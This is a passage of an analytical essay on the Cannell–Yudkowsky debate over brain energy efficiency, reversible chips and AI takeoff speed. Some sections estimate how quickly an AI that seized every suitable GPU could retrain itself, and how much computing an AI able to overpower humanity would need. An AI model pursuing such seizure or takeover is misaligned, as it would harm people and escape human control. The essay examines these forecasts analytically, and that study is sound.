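per bit, where C is the wire's stray capacitance (the charge it takes up per volt) and V is the voltage. Ordinary transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, so chips use that voltage in the wires too. A wire could carry a readable signal at about 0.7 millivolts. Because the energy depends on the square of the voltage, chips use some 500,000 times more than the wires themselves require, and it is only a coincidence that this is half a million again.

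With Byrnes's values, the formula gives about 11 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules) per bit per millimetre. Cannell's tile model gives 10 to 100, and he took its agreement with real chips as strong evidence for the model. Byrnes's formula explains that agreement without tiles. It also seems to work for axons. A cell membrane has a capacitance of about one microfarad per square centimetre, so changing the voltage of an axon 0.3 micrometres thick by a tenth of a volt takes around 0.6 eV per nanometre, which is within Cannell's range. That figure depends on the axon's thickness and voltage swing, which another design could change.

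Cannell replied that he regretted calling his wire energy "fundamental". He had meant a trade-off, in which wires can use less energy if they are larger or slower. He still found it telling that evolution and engineers had arrived at similar energies using such different materials. Byrnes doubted that chips would soon avoid their present losses. They would need billions of tiny voltage converters, or a new kind of switch that works at about a millivolt, and nobody has made either at scale.

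A commenter called spxtr tested the tile model on a real product, a rigid coaxial cable 100 metres long. If one watt of signal enters at 5 gigahertz, 94 milliwatts come out and the rest becomes heat. The cable could carry 160 billion bits per second, according to the standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, so it would use about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. That is 200 times less than the 10 femtojoules at the bottom of Cannell's range.

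Cannell replied that real coaxial equipment uses 1 to 5 femtojoules, and that his figure was for the nanoscale wires inside chips and brains, where there is no room for coaxial cable. The first point is weak, because the equipment's figures include the electronics at each end. The second is fair, but it means his law applies only to very thin wires.

### Cooling a smaller brain

Cannell argues that heat prevents the brain from being smaller, even though shorter wires should make it more energy-efficient. He calculates that if the brain could lose heat only by radiation, its surface would already be hot enough to boil blood. Shrinking it tenfold at the same power would raise the temperature to about 1,180 kelvin.

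John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected that brains and chips cool mainly by passing heat to something colder that touches them, such as blood or a metal heatsink, rather than by radiation. By Cannell's account, halving the brain's width would halve the energy its wires use. The surface would be a quarter as large, but heat would have half as far to travel, so Wentworth thought the temperature might not change, though he was unsure about that last step. A designer could also use a colder coolant. Brain tissue is at most about 2.5 degrees warmer than the blood, and liquid nitrogen would allow a difference about a hundred times larger.

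Cannell said he had used radiation only to show how much the brain depends on cooling. He added that synapses would use as much energy in a small brain as in a large one, and that a given flow of coolant can carry away only a limited amount of heat. He is probably right that a smaller brain would strain a blood supply. That helps explain the size of the human head, but it doesn't limit a machine with pumps and refrigeration. Cannell also said that the cooling argument was not central to his case.

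### Which limit did Yudkowsky mean?

Replying under DaemonicSigil's essay, Cannell agreed that he should have written "limits for conventional computation". He said he had never denied that a reversible computer could eventually beat the brain, but he did not think this answered his criticism of Yudkowsky. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, he argues that Yudkowsky must have had irreversible computing in mind, because he blamed the waste on ion pumping and never mentioned reversible machines. Cannell adds that if Yudkowsky had meant reversible machines, he would be conceding that the brain does well by conventional standards, which would weaken his own case.

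DaemonicSigil thought it more natural to read Yudkowsky literally, since he had written of "the thermodynamic limit for its temperature" without restricting it to any type of computer. On that reading, the ratio is about right, or even low. But Yudkowsky's comments in 2023 suggest that he also expected an ordinary, irreversible device to need far fewer molecules. He gave an intuition for this but no calculation.

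A brain that used half a million times less than 10 watts would run on 20 microwatts. At 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second, that leaves 1.25 eV per operation, including wiring, which is about the energy a conventional computer needs for a single reliable bit. A conventional machine therefore could not save that much energy while doing everything the synapses do. To reach 20 microwatts, a machine would have to do the brain's work with far fewer operations or use reversible computing.

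The prize contest ended in July 2023, and its organiser, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, announced the results in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023). He gave $150 each to DaemonicSigil, Byrnes, spxtr and Ege Erdil. Erdil had suggested the test with a cable and pressed both sides to say exactly where they disagreed. Cannell contributed part of the prize money. The awards were for new technical arguments, and Gietelink Oldenziel, who called himself a layman, did not rule on who was right. He had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view. He now found the tile model "likely invalid", but still thought many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs were sensible.

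### Reversible chips so far

A reversible chip would save energy by charging its wires gradually and letting the charge flow back to the supply, and by running the calculation backwards to clear intermediate results instead of erasing them. Both take time, and the faster the chip runs, the more heat it gives off. In 2022 Hannah Earley, then at the University of Cambridge, worked out rigorously how efficient such computers could be. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that she found they would emit much less heat than conventional ones but would always emit some.

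Frank has spent much of his career on the idea. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), he called the trade-off between heat and speed the biggest challenge. He knew of no fundamental limit to how far engineers could improve it, but thought there might be one. He said they would also need new circuits, architectures, design tools and programming languages for hardware.

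Earley co-founded Vaire Computing, which Frank later joined. In 2025 the company tested a first chip that recovers part of the energy used in an arithmetic circuit. To get from Cannell's 10,000 eV per multiplication down to DaemonicSigil's 0.32 eV, a chip would have to recover all but about 0.003% of the energy it uses.

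## How much room above human intelligence would an inefficient brain leave?

Yudkowsky is interested in the energy that neurons use mainly as evidence about something else, the quality of the "software" that runs on them. His inference in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* has three steps:

1. Neurons are very old, yet they still use about half a million times the minimum energy for their computing.
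2. The biological software for general intelligence is much younger than neurons.
3. Selection has had less time to improve that software, so it is probably less than 1% as efficient as it could be.

Yudkowsky does not say what his 1% figure measures. It most naturally means the computation a perfect design would need for some piece of thinking, divided by the computation the brain uses for it. If he is right, better software alone could get more than a hundred times as much thinking out of the same hardware.

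### From joules to thoughts

Age is a weak guide to efficiency. ATP synthase is about three times as old as the first nervous systems, and a threefold difference in age can hardly explain a 500,000-fold gap in efficiency. Neurons also have to send signals quickly and reliably through thin fibres. Any conventional design needs energy to do this, and another billion years of selection would not remove that need.

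Cannell also doubts that the brain's software is young. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* he argues that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain running an old, general learning method. On his account, tripling the brain's size and greatly lengthening childhood gave humans roughly ten times the training, which was enough for language. The recent part is culture, which each person has to learn.

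But Cannell exempts much of that recent part from his own claims. In footnotes to *Brain Efficiency*, he excludes the methods people use to discover physical theories or design AI programs, and accepts a "quite strong" case that brains are inefficient at newer tasks such as multiplying large numbers. These abilities matter most to whether a machine could do better science. Even if Cannell is right about the older abilities, his argument leaves plenty of room for machines to surpass humans at these newer ones.

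The weakest part of Yudkowsky's inference is the move from joules per operation to quality of thought. Cannell's sequel of April 2023, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, has a formula that helps to separate the two. Simplified, it is

intelligence ≤ (intelligence per operation) × (operations per joule) × (joules)

with a similar limit in dollars. The half-million figure concerns operations per joule, but Yudkowsky's conclusion is about intelligence per operation. If somebody made neurons half a million times cheaper to run and changed nothing else, the result would be the same person with a smaller appetite.

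The energy saved could power more operations, but how much they help depends on the program. In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano compared Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer chess championship, with a modern one. Modern software could have won that championship with about 50 times less spending on computing, and modern hardware with over 1,000 times less. But software mattered far more for reaching the standard of 2015, because the old program gained so little from extra computing.

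One commenter on Cannell's sequel pointed out that Einstein did far more for science than an average person without performing any more operations per second. Cannell replied that fame exaggerates such differences, and that among the 100 billion people who have ever lived, nobody seems to have been ten times better than John von Neumann. That may show a plateau for human brains, but not for minds of other designs. Another commenter asked why Cannell's arguments would not also have ruled out the human lead over chimpanzees. Cannell answered that language was a one-time change. Either way, brains made of much the same parts differ enormously in what they can do, so energy efficiency is a poor measure of ability.

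Yudkowsky warns against a similar mistake in the same essay. He writes that the brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AI should arrive once computers can get 20 watts. His use of the ion pumps is consistent with that warning, because he cites them only to show that evolution leaves large inefficiencies.

Yudkowsky's argument from serial speed does not depend on energy. Cannell replies that a chip with nearly 100 billion transistors wastes almost all of them if it does one thing at a time, and that modern AI grew out of highly parallel programs. This is a good point about hardware, but today's strongest models also reason in long written chains, producing one word or part of a word at a time, so they benefit from taking many steps in sequence.

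### Cannell's case for a slower takeoff

Cannell, by contrast, thinks the brain is already near practical limits, so matching it would use up most of the possible improvement and takeoff would be slower. If the brain were six orders of magnitude from those limits, he writes in *Brain Efficiency*, hardware could improve about a millionfold after AI had matched the brain. He thought this might take two decades at the rate of progress at the time, but that AIs designing their own successors could shorten it greatly, producing a fast takeoff.

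This covers only hardware. Cannell accepted in the comments on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that the main uncertainty was how much software could improve. He expected little sudden improvement, because evolution and human researchers had both searched widely and arrived at neural networks.

In the sequel, Cannell estimated how fast an AI could retrain itself if it seized every suitable chip. He put a human lifetime of learning at 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations on graphics chips (GPUs). The world had fewer than a million high-end GPUs, each doing about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so together they could do about 10²⁶ in a day. He assumed that each further level of ability takes ten times as much training as the last. If human level takes 10²⁶ operations, the AI could not finish one more level in a week. If it takes 10²⁴, Cannell thought the AI might gain three levels in that time, though by his figures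 it would gain two and be halfway through the third.

Cannell also argues that the brain thinks in close to the minimum number of steps. People recognise objects and do similar tasks in a tenth of a second to a second, and each step between brain areas takes about 10 milliseconds, so the whole task takes between a dozen and a hundred steps, which is impressively few. But vision is ancient and matters to survival, and his only reason for extending the result to other thinking is that the cortex is a general learner. A mathematician who spends a 40-hour week on a proof has time for about 14 million such steps, and nobody has shown that a better mind would need nearly as many.

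Cannell concludes from this that no superintelligence on ordinary hardware could think much faster than an artificial brain "on equivalent hardware at the same clock rate". Because this compares two machines, it doesn't limit how much faster than a person a machine could think. By his figures, chips run at about a million times the rate of neurons. An artificial brain as efficient as ours would need about 10 kilowatts to think a thousand times faster than we do, and 10 megawatts to think a million times faster. He expects AIs to become much smarter than people, mainly by running faster on more power.

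Cannell's evidence on learning compares brains with the AI of 2022. By his estimate, the Go program AlphaZero reached champion level after about 40,000 games, roughly as many as a professional plays in ten years, but it examined many more imagined positions per move. The language model GPT-3 trained on about 100 billion words, ten times what a person takes in over a long life, and Cannell estimated that such models would need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a person to match human performance. So brains needed less data, at least for language, but that only shows they learned more efficiently than the machines of the day. He adds that brains and neural networks follow the same general scaling law, which he considers the best possible, but two learners can follow the same law and still differ a thousandfold in how much data they need.

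### Buying more power and more chips

Several commenters thought the energy dispute hardly mattered. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where much of this debate took place, commented on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that a superintelligence would "just make a brain the size of a factory". Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked who would care if an AI used ten thousand times as much energy per computation as von Neumann, provided it was smarter and thought a thousand times faster. He believed electricity made up less than a tenth of the cost of computing. Byrnes and Wentworth raised similar objections.

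A machine that used 1,000 times the power of a 20-watt brain would draw 20 kilowatts. At $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $2 an hour, which is less than the minimum wage in most rich countries. Running 250 million of these machines would take five terawatts, about one and a half times the total energy use of the United States, but a single one-gigawatt power station could run 50,000 of them.

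The brain's 20 watts also exclude the energy needed to feed it. Another commenter noted that American brains use 6.6 gigawatts in total, while the country's food system uses about 500 gigawatts. The food system therefore uses about 1.5 kilowatts per person, and the 20-kilowatt machine would use only about 13 times that.

Cannell agreed that energy would not be a tight constraint on the first human-level AI, but he thought it would be for a superintelligence. He assumed that one human-level AI would need ten GPUs and 10 kilowatts, and that an AI able to overpower humanity might need the equivalent of 10 billion brains, or 100 billion GPUs and 100 terawatts. Habryka thought the equivalent of 10 million brains would probably be enough, because people coordinate so badly. On Cannell's figures, that would take 100 million GPUs and 100 gigawatts. The two estimates differ a thousandfold because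 they rest on different guesses about how much intelligence a takeover requires, which measurements of neurons cannot settle.

Chips were a more immediate obstacle than electricity. Cannell pointed out that a one-gigawatt power station could in theory supply about a million GPUs, while Nvidia, the main manufacturer, was making only a few hundred thousand high-end ones a year. Habryka agreed that GPU production was the bottleneck but thought this was a reason to stop arguing about energy.

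Cannell's point about robots is stronger. A 20-kilowatt onboard computer alone would drain a typical electric-car battery in three or four hours. He expects people to stay economically useful for a long time as efficient general-purpose robots, even after AI takes over most well-paid intellectual work. A data centre could control robots remotely, but only where the connection is fast and reliable enough.

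Yudkowsky's later case for headroom relies less on thermodynamics. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, the argument starts with speed. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even a fast neuron fires only about a hundred times. If a machine needed 1,000 switching operations to do the work of one spike, it could still think about 10,000 times faster than a person. Yudkowsky and Soares add that data centres have far more memory than a brain, and that people can copy a trained AI.

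This version avoids the doubtful inference from wasted energy to bad software, but it runs into Cannell's argument about memory. A GPU has to keep fetching the strengths of a network's connections from memory, and in 2022 one GPU could hold less than a thousandth of what a brain-sized network needs. A thousand GPUs could hold the network and run a thousand copies of it, but each copy would think at about human speed. The 10,000-fold figure is therefore what transistors might allow in a suitable machine, and a large network on ordinary GPUs would fall well short of it.

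### The record to late 2026

Chips have become more energy-efficient since Cannell wrote, but slowly. According to Tunguz (2026), in *Mainframes became personal. So will your data center*, GPU efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years over the past 15 years. At that rate, a millionfold improvement would take 54 years, not the two decades Cannell allowed. Manufacturers report faster progress for whole systems. AMD, for example, says its large AI systems are about four times as efficient as its 2024 baseline, according to TechRadar's *Same compute, fewer resources*.

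Spending on AI chips has grown much faster than their efficiency. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from about $15 billion in the year to January 2023 to about $115 billion in the year to January 2025, nearly eightfold. If efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, it rises by only about two-thirds in two years. AI companies have therefore gained computing power largely by buying more chips and electricity, as Cannell's critics had expected. Cannell had doubted that anyone could soon supply a gigawatt data centre with chips, but companies have since begun building sites of that size.

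Cannell was right that chips would be scarce. *Topic Overview* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports that demand still exceeds supply. But his limit on retraining is now looser, because the world has far more than the million high-end GPUs he allowed for. He had expected hardware to grow, and argued that this growth also strengthens the people and AIs that a runaway system would have to overcome.

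Software has improved too. Tunguz reports that small models running on local machines delivered 5.3 times as much "intelligence per watt" on everyday chat and reasoning questions in 2025 as in 2023. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7. The software of 2023 therefore had room for at least a threefold improvement on such questions, but the brain's software may have more or less.

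For short answers, computers may already use about as little energy as people. *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) puts an ordinary chatbot reply at about 0.3 watt-hours, enough to run a 20-watt brain for 54 seconds. Most people would need longer than that to write the reply. The figure leaves out the energy used to train the model, and an AI agent that works on a problem for hours uses far more.

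Results in mathematics are the clearest evidence that AI does not need a brain's efficiency to outdo most people. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by solving five of the six problems. The models ran in data centres, on chips much less efficient than the brain by Cannell's accounting. We cannot infer from their scores how little energy the best possible mathematician would need, or how much better than people a mind could become.
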